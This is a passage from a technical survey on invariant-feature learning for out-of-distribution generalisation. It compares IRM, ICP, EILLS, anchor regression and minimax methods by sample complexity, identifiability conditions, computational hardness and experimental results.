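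Their diversity assumption requires the distributions of the inputs, of the inputs given the label, and of the label given the inputs to vary between environments. The two environments in the example with the bit T meet this description, and T passes all three tests. Specifying what varies is therefore not enough for a guarantee without also restricting the representation.

### Comparison with the linear condition

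Like linear general position, the conditions for latent-variable models require the environments to differ in enough independent directions. In both cases, violations have measure zero only if the parameters can vary freely, and near-violations cause problems with finite data.

The conditions require different things to be independent. General position concerns the risk gradients at every wrong linear predictor, while the conditions of Lu and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues concern a single matrix of distribution parameters and do not involve the rank of the representation. Assuming an exponential family limits the differences between environments to finitely many functions, which makes it possible to count equations, as linearity does in Theorem 9.

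The table gives the smallest number of environments that each count allows. The figures for iCaRL assume a binary label and no extra functions from the neural network.

| Invariant features c | Varying features q | Linear general position at r = c | iCaRL | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 9 | 20 | 11 | 19 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 | 36 | 65 |

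The nonlinear results sometimes need fewer environments than Theorem 9, but that does not mean the nonlinear problem is easier. Theorem 9 assumes no particular distribution for the latent features, and its guarantee extends to inputs far outside the training region. The nonlinear results assume a family of distributions. In iCaRL, that family gives every latent value a positive density in every environment, so new feature values do not arise. However, the nonlinear results recover individual latent features, which is more than prediction requires.

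## How much data and computing does recovery take?

The results so far assume that an engineer knows the training distributions exactly. In practice the engineer has n observations from each environment, and because of sampling error can only require approximate invariance. The amount of data needed depends heavily on how much the environments differ. Even with enough data, there may be no fast way to find the invariant features.

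### Exact invariance fails on samples

In Kamath and colleagues' two-bit model, X₁ (the digit) and X₂ (the colour) differ from the label with probabilities α and βₑ. With training environments (0.25, 0.1), (0.25, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.3), IRM finds the correct predictor, 0.5X₁. To imitate sampling error, Kamath and colleagues change the environments to (0.245, 0.105), (0.255, 0.195) and (0.251, 0.302), and scalar IRM returns the zero predictor. Errors of this size are typical of samples with several thousand observations per environment.

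The scalar condition gives one equation per environment, and the predictor here has only two coefficients, so three slightly inconsistent equations have no common solution except zero. The first two altered environments alone still have an exact solution, but it is about 0.40X₁ − 0.08X₂. In general, sampling error usually leaves some non-zero linear solutions when there are at most d environments and eliminates them all when there are more. This is awkward for Theorem 9, which needs 2d environments to cover representations of every non-zero rank.

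The full invariance condition, which allows any function as a head, is even more fragile. In the altered environments, the average label when X₁ = 1 is 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498, so X₁ fails the condition with any two of them. With continuous features, the problem is instead that almost any representation passes, because no feature value is likely to occur in two samples, as in the date-stamp example.

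IRMv1 allows small violations because it penalises them instead of forbidding them. In the three altered environments, 0.5X₁ has a total squared gradient of 0.000051, and its total loss is 0.374 lower than that of the zero predictor. The zero predictor therefore can't minimise the IRMv1 objective until the penalty weight λ exceeds about 7,300. In Kamath and colleagues' calculations, the altered environments give much the same predictor as the exact ones while λ is small, but the predictor abruptly collapses to zero as λ increases.

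The squared gradient at the correct predictor shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size. λ can therefore increase with n, but should grow more slowly than n. Kamath and colleagues also suggest increasing λ at a suitable rate, but don't specify one. For full IRM, they propose accepting a head whose loss is within ε of the best possible in each environment, but how to implement this remains open.

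More environments cannot make up for too few observations in each one. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) points out that, with a fixed number of observations per environment, the estimated relation between features and label is biased in every environment, however many environments there are. The IRM penalty has a similar bias because the square of an estimated gradient exceeds the square of the true gradient, on average, by the variance of the estimate. Averaging over more environments does not remove this bias, but multiplying two gradients estimated from separate halves of the data does.

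### How many observations do IRM and ERM need?

In their 2020 paper on sample complexity, Ahuja and colleagues relax the scalar constraint by minimising the training loss over all predictors whose average squared gradient is at most ε. They compare this version of IRM with ERM over the same finite set of H candidate predictors.

The table gives the total number of observations across all environments that is enough to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. L bounds the loss, L′ bounds its derivative with respect to the scalar head, and ν is the acceptable excess risk.

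| Type of shift | ERM | IRM with tolerance ε |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | (8L²/ν²) log(2H/δ) | The larger of (8L²/ν²) log(4H/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) log(2/δ) |
| Confounded or anti-causal | No number is enough | (16L′⁴/ε²) log(2H/δ) |

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the average label for each input does not, so both methods have the same correct answer. If L = L′ = 1, ν = ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and there are a million candidates, the bounds are about 14,000 observations for ERM and 14,600 for IRM. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that neither method has a clear advantage.

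That conclusion depends on the tolerance ε. The second term in IRM's bound ensures that sampling error does not make the correct predictor fail the test. This term does not depend on H, because it concerns only that one predictor, but it grows quickly as ε shrinks. With ε = 0.01 it is 590,000, so under covariate shift a strict tolerance can make IRM's bound far higher than ERM's for no benefit.

In the second row, a spurious feature is an effect of the label (anti-causal) or shares a hidden cause with it (confounded). ERM remains biased here even with infinite data. IRM comes within √ε of the correct linear predictor v₀ if general position holds with the margin described earlier. With the same numbers as before, about 28,000 observations guarantee a distance of at most 0.32, and 2.8 million guarantee 0.1. Halving the distance multiplies the bound on the required sample by 16, compared with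 about four for the required sample in ordinary linear regression, so these bounds may well be pessimistic.

More complex models also need more environments. If the label is a polynomial of degree p in the invariant features, Ahuja and colleagues require on the order of dᵖ environments, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs and a quadratic relation, that is on the order of 400 environments.

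They compared IRM and ERM on four versions of Colored MNIST, with between 1,000 and 60,000 training images. The two had similar errors on the covariate-shift version, in which the colour is random but the sampling favours images whose colour matches the label. IRM did much better in the original anti-causal version and in a hybrid one. In the confounded version, the colour indicates whether the label has been flipped. ERM's test error there was 70%. IRM's was 45%, which is only slightly better than guessing and far from the 25% that a predictor based on the digit alone could achieve.

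An engineer cannot always tell from the training data which row of the table applies. In the altered version of Example 1, where only the variance of X₁ changes, the training environments look like a pure covariate shift. Both methods then learn the same predictor, which fails in other environments.

### Diversity and the critical sample size

None of the bounds in the table shows directly how the required sample depends on how different the environments are. Zhou and colleagues derive this for a linear Gaussian model. The label is a weighted sum of c invariant features plus noise, and the d − c spurious features are

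X_sp = μₑY + noise,

where only the vector μₑ differs between environments. The aim is to recover the c-dimensional subspace of inputs that contains the invariant features.

To measure diversity, they take the expected value of each spurious feature given the invariant ones and calculate its range across environments. Their measure, γ, is the root mean square of the largest range. In the model above, γ equals the largest difference between two environments in any entry of μₑ.

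A large γ does not guarantee recovery. If twenty hospitals differ greatly in the brightness of their scanners but in nothing else, γ is large, but the data do not expose any other spurious feature. Zhou and colleagues therefore also use the environment-difference matrix introduced earlier,

F = sum over pairs of environments of (μₑ − μₑ′)(μₑ − μₑ′)ᵀ.

If F has full rank, d − c, the training distributions identify the invariant subspace, apart from exceptions of measure zero. Full rank requires at least d − c + 1 environments, and it is sufficient but not necessary for identification. If μₑ is the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the subspace.

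Recovering the subspace is also harder than recovering the predictor. Suppose d = 20 and c = 4, but the vectors μₑ all lie in one plane. The other 14 spurious directions are then pure noise, and no experiment of this kind can separate them from invariant features unrelated to the label. But three environments are usually enough to find the plane. An engineer can remove the plane and run an ordinary regression on the remaining inputs. This gives the noise directions zero weight, so the predictor still works if one of them becomes correlated with the label in a new environment.

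With enough diversity, the smallest achievable mean squared error in the subspace is of order

c(d − c)/(nm).

The error is the distance between the projection matrices onto the true and estimated subspaces. The numerator is the number of parameters needed to specify a c-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, so the formula is the familiar ratio of parameters to observations. Zhou and colleagues assume the regularity conditions behind it rather than deriving them, including the condition that the invariance violation grows with the square of the distance from the correct subspace.

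When diversity is low, each observation contains less evidence about the subspace, in proportion to γ². This leads to a critical sample size for each environment:

n* = C₀ · c(d − c)/(mγ²).

With fewer than n*/2 observations per environment, the worst-case error of every estimator stays above a fixed constant. With more than 2n*, some estimator has a mean squared error of at most a constant times c(d − c)/(nmγ²). The following values are for d = 20, c = 4 and m = 20, which give 4 × 16 = 64 parameters.

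| Diversity γ | Critical size per environment | Total over 20 environments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 C₀ | 64 C₀ |
| 0.5 | 12.8 C₀ | 256 C₀ |
| 0.1 | 320 C₀ | 6,400 C₀ |

Reducing γ from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies the required sample size by 25. The constant C₀ is unspecified and depends on the noise and the covariance matrices, so the formula is useful for comparing designs but not for calculating a sample size.

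The result also assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of F is at least a constant times γ², so that every spurious direction varies to a comparable degree. Comparing this eigenvalue across different numbers of environments requires dividing F by m², because duplicating every environment would otherwise quadruple the eigenvalue without adding diversity.

### What the diversity experiments show

Zhou and colleagues tested these ideas on synthetic data and images. The synthetic runs normally have d = 20, c = 4 and four environments. The full-rank condition requires 17 environments. With four, the rank of F is at most 3 instead of the required 16, so the theorem does not apply to these runs. Recovery is still possible because each invariant feature is one of the observed inputs. The algorithm only has to determine, for each input separately, whether its relation to the label varies, and two environments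 can be enough for that.

Accuracy in these runs is the share of selected inputs that are truly invariant. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased accuracy from 20% to 100%. At γ = 0.1 the method did no better than random selection, since four of the 20 inputs are invariant. Increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 raised accuracy from 70% to 100%, and a tenfold increase in the signal-to-noise ratio raised it from 75% to 93%.

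On Colored MNIST, Zhou and colleagues use the difference between the training environments' colour-flip probabilities as a proxy for γ. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of test images.

| γ | Training images | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 54% | 61% |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 69% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 2,000 | 76% | 84% |

Both methods improve with diversity, but IRM leads ERM by seven or eight points in every row. At γ = 0 the environments are identical, so they contain no information about which feature is spurious, and invariance cannot explain the lead there. The penalty may be acting as a regulariser. I therefore read the table as evidence that diverse data make the task easier for both methods, not that IRM makes better use of them.

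More data also helped. With γ = 0.4, IRM's accuracy in the test environment was 10 points below that of a network trained on grayscale images when there were 500 images, and 2 points below when there were 2,000.

The experiments on photographs are weaker evidence about diversity, because their "high diversity" setting lowers the strength of the spurious correlation from 0.9 to zero, which makes the task easier for any method. They use CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the spurious feature, and Waterbirds, where the task is to classify birds and the background is spurious. In the high-diversity setting, ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 76% to 89% on CelebA and from 68% to 84% on Waterbirds.

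Zhou and colleagues suggest training an ordinary ERM model and calculating the range of each learned feature's correlation with the label across environments. If the median range is small, they advise collecting more varied environments before collecting more data from similar ones. This seems sensible when spurious features are numerous. But if they are a minority, the median can be close to zero even when their correlations vary a great deal, so the largest ranges are worth checking too.

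### Why finding an invariant set can be hard

Statistical bounds of this kind usually assume an estimator that searches every candidate subset of the inputs. There are about a million subsets for 20 inputs and about 10¹⁵ for 50. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that exhaustive methods took more than half an hour with only 25 inputs.

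Gu and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even with two environments and exact covariances. Their proof translates 3SAT, a standard hard problem, into the question of whether any set of inputs has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both environments. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether all the clauses in a list can hold together, where each clause has three true-or-false conditions and holds if at least one of them does.

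The translation creates seven inputs for each clause, one for each way of satisfying it, plus one extra input, so k clauses become a regression problem with 7k + 1 inputs. In the first environment the inputs are uncorrelated, and regression on any set of them gives each input a coefficient of 1. In the second, the translation sets the covariances so that all the coefficients equal 1 only if the set contains the extra input and exactly one input per clause, with no contradictions between them. Each invariant set therefore corresponds to one solution of the original problem.

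Regression is easy in each of these environments on its own, but finding a set of inputs on which the two agree is hard. The problem remains hard when at most one such set exists, so the difficulty does not come from choosing among many solutions. It also remains hard when each input correlates with only a few others.

Accepting an approximate answer does not make the problem much easier. Gu and colleagues show that a fast algorithm that always came within a relative squared error of 1/(20d) of some invariant predictor would also solve 3SAT. A refined version of the proof replaces this threshold with d^(−a), for any fixed a > 0. More data cannot lower the error, since the covariances are already exact. In sparse regression, by contrast, fast methods such as the lasso are less accurate than exhaustive search but still improve with more data.

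The proof relies on Φ selecting individual inputs. If Φ could be any matrix, deciding whether a non-zero invariant predictor exists would usually be trivial with two environments and more than two inputs, because the two ellipsoids of solutions described earlier would meet at points other than zero. An engineer would still have to find the solution with the lowest training loss, and the theorem does not cover how hard that is.

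### A barrier that comes from prediction

Zhou and colleagues study a problem in which the invariant feature can be any direction in the input space. Their result depends on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. They assume that labelled data can be generated so that the label depends on the inputs Z only through v·Z, where v is a hidden direction with few non-zero entries, and that no polynomial-time algorithm can find v from this data, even though polynomially many samples contain enough information to do so.

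To turn this into an invariance problem, they generate such data independently in each environment and append one spurious input,

W = μₑY + noise.

The direction v is now the only invariant feature that predicts the label. An exhaustive search can find v from polynomially many samples by scoring every direction on a fine grid. The score is how well the direction predicts the label, minus a penalty if its covariance with the label varies between environments. A fast algorithm that came close to the same answer would also reveal v, which would contradict the assumption.

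Two environments are enough for this argument because they only have to expose W, and any two different values of μₑ do that. The hard part, finding v, is the same in every environment and would be just as hard with only one. The theorem therefore shows that learning invariant features can be as hard as learning predictive ones. It does not show that the invariance requirement itself adds difficulty. Gu and colleagues establish that result for sets of inputs.

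| | Gu and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Object to find | A set of inputs with equal coefficients | A single predictive direction |
| Information available | Exact covariances | Polynomially many samples |
| Assumption | P ≠ NP | No fast algorithm finds the hidden direction v |
| Hard cases | The worst case | Typical cases from a particular generator |
| Source of the difficulty | Agreement between environments | Prediction within each environment |

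The second assumption is motivated by the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of fully connected nodes hidden in a random network. Many researchers believe this is hard when the group is small, but Zhou and colleagues state that their assumption does not follow from known results about the problem. The assumption also excludes the simplest linear Gaussian model, where uncorrelated inputs would reveal v through their covariances with the label. The hardness result and the sample-size formulas therefore apply to different models.

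In the same paper's experiments on synthetic data where spurious inputs partly imitate invariant ones, exhaustive search reached a given accuracy with up to 27 times fewer samples than the best polynomial-time method. These data do not follow the construction in the proof. With four invariant inputs out of 20, there are only 4,845 subsets to check, which takes a computer very little time, so exhaustive search is the practical choice for problems this small.

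### Easier cases

Neither hardness result rules out fast recovery when the data have a helpful structure. Zhou and colleagues list four such structures:

- The invariant subspace involves only a few inputs, so there are fewer subsets to search.
- A matrix of differences between environments clearly separates the spurious directions from the invariant ones.
- The correlation of each spurious input with the label varies visibly between environments, while that of each invariant input does not.
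- The invariant and spurious features are uncorrelated within each environment.

Their own label-shift model has the second structure whenever F has full rank, which is also the condition that makes the invariant subspace identifiable. The covariance between the inputs and the label varies across environments only in a spurious part proportional to μₑ, so the subspace is easy to compute with an eigenvalue decomposition like the one in ISR-Mean.

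In the third case, an engineer can screen the inputs one at a time. If the ranges of the correlations of spurious and invariant inputs differ by at least Δ, each environment needs on the order of log(dm)/Δ² observations, so thousands of irrelevant inputs add little to the number required. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for nonlinear relations that kernel methods can represent, provided there is a clear margin. Its sample requirement has a screening term that grows with log d and a term for estimating the relations themselves, and the second term determines the total.

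Gu and colleagues compromise between screening and exhaustive search by checking only sets of at most k inputs. Their method gives each input a penalty based on the most stable set that contains it, then fits a single regression to the pooled data. If every truly invariant input belongs to some invariant set of size k or less, a large enough penalty weight removes the spurious inputs and recovers the correct coefficients. With 100 inputs and k = 2, the method checks 5,050 sets instead of about 10³⁰.

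The estimation error of this method is at most of order √(d(log n + k log d)/n). This bound does not improve with the number of environments, m, whereas the rate for ordinary pooled regression, √(d/(nm)), does. If the condition on small sets fails, the method may penalise inputs that it should keep. This can happen when several causes of the label are correlated and only the full set has stable coefficients.

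Restricting how environments differ can remove the need to search over subsets. Wang and colleagues assume that each environment adds its own random disturbance to the inputs and leaves the causal relations unchanged. Their method, NegDRO, minimises the worst weighted combination of the training risks, allowing some weights to be negative. With only non-negative weights, a predictor can have a much lower risk in one environment than in another. Negative weights penalise any such difference, so the solution must have equal risks in every environment.

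The resulting problem is not convex, but under their conditions on the disturbances every stationary point is a global optimum. A standard gradient method therefore recovers the causal predictor in polynomial time, and two environments can be enough however many inputs there are. This does not contradict the NP-hardness result, because that result also allows covariances that do not come from such disturbances. The model also excludes Example 1, where the noise in Y differs between environments. The correct predictor there has risks of 10 and 20, so a method that requires equal risks would reject it.

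## What can be guaranteed with too few environments?

With too few environments, several predictors fit the training data equally well, and no algorithm can identify the correct one. Weaker guarantees are still possible if an engineer settles for finding some of the causes of the label, considers only measured variables, limits how far new environments may shift, or aims for low average risk instead of low worst-case risk.

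### Finding some of the causes

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, introduced invariant causal prediction (ICP). They assume that Y is a linear function of some of the measured inputs plus noise, and that the noise is independent of those inputs and has the same distribution in every environment. The direct causes of Y satisfy this assumption if no environment intervenes on Y itself and no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes.

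ICP has three steps:

1. For every subset of the inputs, test whether the regression of Y on that subset has the same coefficients and the same residual distribution in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Return the inputs that belong to all of these subsets.

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α, every variable ICP returns is a true cause. This is because the set of true causes is one of the subsets tested, and if the test accepts it, the intersection of accepted subsets can contain only true causes. Only this one test has to be right, so there is no need to correct for the number of subsets. The guarantee holds for any number of environments, but with a single environment ICP returns nothing, because the empty set always passes.

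ICP also gives confidence intervals for the causal coefficients by combining the intervals from all accepted subsets. The combined intervals cover the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α.

The altered version of Example 1, where only the variance of X₁ differs between environments, shows the benefit of taking an intersection. Two subsets pass the invariance test, {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}. IRM chooses {X₁, X₂} because its training loss is lower, while ICP returns their intersection, {X₁}. The coefficients remain ambiguous, since X₁ has a weight of 1 in the regression on {X₁} and 0.091 in the regression on {X₁, X₂}.

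ICP's guarantee is about which variables are causes, so it does not bound the OOD risk when ICP finds only some of them. For example, if ICP finds one of two causes, a predictor based on that one can have an arbitrarily large error in an environment where the other takes extreme values.

### When ICP finds every cause

Peters and colleagues prove that ICP recovers all the causes in linear Gaussian models, given unlimited data, under any of these conditions:

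- Besides the undisturbed environment, there is one environment for each input in which an experimenter fixes only that input, at a value other than its usual mean. With d inputs, this takes d + 1 environments.
- The same holds, but the experimenter changes the input's noise instead of fixing its value.
- There are two environments, and in the second the noise of every input changes by its own random amount.

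A single intervention can also be enough. If one cause of Y is directly affected by all the others, then for almost all values of the model's parameters, intervening on that cause alone identifies all the causes of Y, even when it isn't known which input was intervened on.

Without the condition on the mean, ICP can miss every cause. Let Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, where X₂ = −X₁ + noise, so that the two effects of X₁ on Y cancel. Suppose one experiment fixes X₁ at 0, another fixes X₂ at 0, and the noise terms of X₁ and X₂ have the same distribution. Then Y has the same distribution in both experiments as in the observational environment, so the empty set passes the invariance test and ICP returns no causes.

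In the population, adding environments can only enlarge the set that ICP returns, because each one can eliminate further subsets. With a fixed total number of observations, however, more environments mean fewer observations in each, and the tests lose power. Merging environments makes the tests more powerful but can hide differences that would have eliminated a subset.

An engineer with only one dataset can also create environments by splitting it on a variable that Y does not affect, such as one recorded before Y. The guarantee still holds, although the split may not reveal any causes. Splitting on Y or one of its effects would invalidate the guarantee.

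Searching all subsets takes a lot of computation (see the section on computing). If at most three of 50 inputs are causes, there are only 20,876 subsets to test. Another option is to select promising inputs first with a method such as the lasso. If this step keeps all the causes with probability at least 1 − α, the overall guarantee weakens from 1 − α to 1 − 2α.

### Selecting measured variables with two environments

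Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, make a stronger claim under a weaker form of invariance. They assume that the average of Y given its important inputs is the same linear function in every environment, but allow the noise distribution to change. Their estimator, EILLS, minimises

average training loss + λ · (sum, over the inputs with non-zero weight, of the average over environments of (E[Xⱼ(Y − v·X)])²).

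The EILLS penalty is zero only if the prediction error is uncorrelated with every selected input in every environment. IRMv1 imposes only one equation per environment, so correlations with different inputs can cancel. EILLS prevents this cancellation and therefore excludes the false solution in the two-bit model of Kamath and colleagues.

An input is spurious if its product with the noise in Y, averaged over the environments, is not zero. The identification condition requires the regression coefficients to differ between at least two environments for every subset of inputs that contains a spurious one. If this condition holds and λ is large enough, the correct predictor is the only minimiser. Two environments can be enough however many inputs there are, because each such subset needs only one difference in its coefficients to be ruled out.

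The smallest example of Fan and colleagues has one cause and one effect:

Y = X₁ + noise,  X₂ = sY + noise.

X₁ and the noise in Y each have variance 0.5, the noise in X₂ has variance 1, and only s varies. Two environments identify X₁ if s₁ and s₂ differ and their product is not 1. The second condition is needed because, for example, when s = 0.5 in one environment and s = 2 in the other, the regression of Y on X₂ has a coefficient of 0.4 in both. The regressions on X₁ and X₂ also have the same average squared error, 0.5, so the training loss cannot be used to choose between them.

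The table compares ICP and EILLS on three datasets, with unlimited data and a suitable λ.

| Data | ICP | EILLS |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1, where the variances of X₁ and of the noise in Y change | Rejects every subset | X₁ |
| Altered Example 1, where only the variance of X₁ changes | X₁ | X₁ and X₂ |
| One cause and one effect, with s = 1 and s = 0.5 | Nothing | X₁ |

ICP's assumption is false in the first row because the noise distribution changes. EILLS fails in the second row because its identification condition does not hold.

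In the third row, Y has the same distribution in both environments, so the empty set passes ICP's test. The same data would arise if no measured variable caused Y and X₁ were an effect of Y with a fixed coefficient of 0.5. ICP cannot rule this out, so it returns the empty set, whereas EILLS's identification condition excludes it by assumption. More environments with other values of s would not change ICP's result.

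### The price of EILLS

λ has to be large when the environments are similar. The threshold that Fan and colleagues derive depends on the ratio between the squared average bias of the regression coefficients and the variance of that bias across environments. For cows and camels, a moderate λ is enough if the animals stand on their usual background in 90% of one environment's photographs and 60% of the other's. If the figures are 90% and 89%, the threshold is much higher and estimation needs more data. In Example 1, λ must exceed about 160 before EILLS prefers X₁ to the pair, and the threshold in the theorem, which is only sufficient, is far higher.

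With finite data, λ can also be too large. In a simulation with 12 inputs, two environments and 300 observations in each, values of λ between 15 and 3,000 kept all three causes and removed every spurious input. Above about 4,000, the estimator began to select a model with only one cause.

When the problem is well conditioned, the estimation error is at most of order

√(d/(nm)) + d/n,

where n is the number of observations per environment. Adding environments reduces only the first term. With 20 inputs and 1,000 observations per environment, the two terms are equal at 50 environments, so further environments improve the bound little unless n also increases.

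In the same simulation model, the squared error of pooled least squares stayed near 4 as the sample grew, while EILLS had an error of about 0.1 with 200 observations per environment. ICP still missed causes with 1,000 observations. IRM's results differed only slightly from those of pooled least squares, even though Fan and colleagues used the true answer to choose its penalty.

Like ICP, the exact estimator must search all subsets, and *Fast and robust invariant generalized linear models* (2025) gives its running time as order 2ᵈ or more. Fan and colleagues also describe a continuous approximation that can be optimized with gradient descent and test it with 70 inputs, but it isn't guaranteed to find the global minimum.

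*Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) extends the method to neural networks. The average label given the important inputs can be any function of them, as long as that function is the same in every environment. One network predicts the label, and a second searches for functions of the selected inputs that correlate with the prediction error. If it finds none, the prediction equals the average label given those inputs. The paper proves that this estimator uses data efficiently under a similar condition on how the environments differ.

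### Why this does not work for mixed features

All these methods select measured variables, so they have only finitely many candidates to exclude. To pass in two environments, a false subset of k inputs must satisfy k equations with no free parameters, which normally happens only by coincidence. A general linear representation has continuous parameters that can take values satisfying the equations, so the number of environments has to grow with the number of spurious features in the latent models.

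EILLS only selects among the given inputs. In the mixed version of Example 1, where the inputs are X₁ + X₂ and X₁ − X₂, EILLS with a large λ therefore returns the zero predictor, although a linear representation can recover X₁. The neural extension also only selects inputs, so it has the same limitation.

### Modelling the spurious inputs as well

*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) also selects measured variables, but it models the spurious inputs instead of only testing for instability. Each input is either invariant or spurious. An invariant input has a single coefficient in the equation for Y, shared by all environments. A spurious input has its own equation, in which it depends on Y with a separate coefficient for each environment.

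Under their linear Gaussian model, the full training distributions identify the invariant set if three kinds of mistake are detectable:

- **Leaving out invariant inputs.** The omitted inputs' total contribution to the mean or variance of Y must differ between two environments.
- **Adding spurious inputs.** The information that the added inputs carry about Y must differ between two environments. This information is the sum of α²/σ², where α is an input's coefficient on Y and σ² is its noise variance.
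- **Exchanging some inputs for others.** The regression coefficients that result from the exchange must differ between two environments.

Two environments can satisfy all three conditions. The example with one cause and one effect fails the first condition because X₁ has the same distribution in both environments, so its contribution to Y never changes. The altered Example 1 violates the second condition because X₂ depends on Y in the same way in every environment.

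These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. The model also assumes that the invariant inputs are independent of each other, which can provide further evidence about which inputs are invariant. In the altered Example 1, the two inputs are correlated, so they cannot both be invariant under this model. The joint distribution therefore rules out the pair that IRM and EILLS choose. This evidence is reliable only if the independence assumption holds, and it may not hold for causes of a disease, which are often correlated.

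The method computes probabilities for the two roles by random sampling, which avoids testing every subset. Each new environment provides evidence about whether a relation is stable, but it also makes the spurious role more complex by adding a coefficient to it. For example, if the prior standard deviation of the spurious coefficients is ten times that of the noise, Zhang and colleagues' approximation implies that each new environment multiplies the prior odds in favour of the invariant role by about ten. A slight instability may therefore not be enough to identify an input as spurious.

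They also show that inputs unrelated to Y can be added to the invariant set without making it unstable. The data then identify only a class of equivalent sets, and finding the smallest requires a further selection step.

### Protection against bounded shifts

OOD risk allows new environments to shift without limit, which is often unrealistic. Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues introduced in 2021, protects only against shifts up to a chosen size. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, analyse it in the model

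X = A + η,  Y = v₀·X + ξ.

A is a shift whose distribution depends on the environment. The noise terms η and ξ have the same joint distribution in every environment, but they may be correlated, for example because a hidden variable affects both X and Y. This model excludes Example 1, where the noise in Y changes.

When environments differ only in the mean of A, anchor regression minimises

pooled training loss + (κ − 1) · (average, over environments, of the squared mean prediction error).

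With κ = 1 this is ordinary pooled regression. As κ grows, the mean error in each environment has to approach zero. The solution minimizes the worst-case risk over all shifts whose second moments are at most κ times those of the training shifts.

In an example with a single input, v₀ = 1, η has variance 1, ξ has variance 2 and their covariance is 1. Without shifts, the best coefficient is 2, because X is correlated with ξ. The table shows how the best coefficient changes with the largest allowed value of E[A²].

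| Largest E[A²] | Best coefficient | Its worst-case risk | Worst-case risk of coefficient 2 | Worst-case risk of coefficient 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 10 | 2 |
| 99 | 1.01 | 1.99 | 100 | 2 |

The correct coefficient, 1, has the same risk for shifts of any size. Anchor regression is somewhat sensitive to shifts, but it has a lower risk than the correct coefficient when they are small.

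Two environments with different means are enough here, since X can shift in only one direction. With more inputs, anchor regression can protect against shifts in the directions that occurred in training, even if v₀ is not identifiable. Its guarantee does not cover other directions.

### Shifts in new directions

Kostin and colleagues study what is achievable when new environments also shift in directions in which the training environments did not. The training data are then consistent with a set of values for v₀, each of which implies a different risk. The worst-case robust risk of a predictor is its largest risk over all allowed shifts and all these values of v₀. The minimax quantity is the smallest worst-case robust risk that any predictor can have.

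Training determines only vₛ, the part of v₀ along the directions in which the inputs shifted. The rest could be arbitrarily long without a further assumption, so Kostin and colleagues require an upper bound C on the length of v₀. The unidentified part then has length at most K = √(C² − ‖vₛ‖²).

If shifts in the new directions have a squared size of at most U, the worst-case robust risk of a predictor v is

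U · (K + ‖v_new‖)² + the worst-case risk under the familiar shifts,

where v_new is the part of v that lies in the new directions. The second term is computable from the training data. The first contains the sum K + ‖v_new‖ because the unidentified part of v₀ may point the opposite way from v_new.

The altered Example 1 fits this model. The second environment adds variation to X₁, which passes through Y to X₂, so both inputs shift together by the same amount. Y also shifts by that amount, so we can conclude only that the two weights in v₀ add up to 1. The data fit equally well if Y is X₁ plus noise of variance 10 or if Y is X₂ plus noise of variance 1 that is correlated with X₂. If C = 1, the candidates for v₀ are (1, 0), (0, 1) and every point on the line segment between them, and K = 0.71.

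Suppose new environments can have the same joint shift as the second training environment and can also move X₁ and X₂ in opposite directions. The worst-case robust risks are then as follows.

| U | Pooled least squares or anchor regression | Minimax quantity | Minimax weights on X₁ and X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.09 and 0.91 |
| 1 | 2.56 | 2.28 | 0.27 and 0.77 |
| 4 | 7.52 | 4.53 | 0.55 and 0.55 |
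| 10 | 17.4 | 7.53 | 0.55 and 0.55 |
| 100 | 166 | 52.5 | 0.55 and 0.55 |

Pooled least squares and anchor regression both give the weights 0.09 and 0.91 here, whatever the value of κ. Once U reaches about 4, the best predictor gives both inputs the same weight, so its prediction doesn't depend on the difference between them, the direction that training left undetermined. Its risk still grows with U, but at a rate of K² = 0.5 instead of 1.65.

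The predictor Ŷ = X₁, which is correct in Example 1, has a worst-case robust risk of 10 + 2U. This is higher than that of least squares at every U in the table, because the training data cannot rule out X₂ as the correct input. For an engineer who knew that X₁ was the cause, the predictor's risk would be a constant 10.

The same pattern holds in general. When shifts in new directions are very small, anchor regression is close to optimal. As the shifts grow, the minimax predictor gradually uses those directions less, and once the shifts are large enough, it ignores them.

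New environments help only if they shift the inputs in new directions. In the example, a third environment that shifted X₂ alone would identify v₀ completely. If environments differ only in their means, each one beyond an unshifted reference adds at most one direction, so d inputs require d + 1 environments. A single environment with random shifts in all directions would also be enough. The guarantee requires an engineer to choose C and U, neither of which can come from the training data.

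Kostin and colleagues tested their minimax method on measurements of gene activity in single cells. They predicted each of 28 genes from the three most closely related ones, training on cells without interventions and 20 cells in which an intervention had suppressed one of the three. When the test cells came from the same intervention, anchor regression and a related method that also uses changes in variance performed best. When some test cells came from interventions on the other two genes, both of these methods did worse than ordinary least squares, and the minimax method had the lowest error. Its advantage grew with the share of such cells.

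### Modelling the environment's effect on the label

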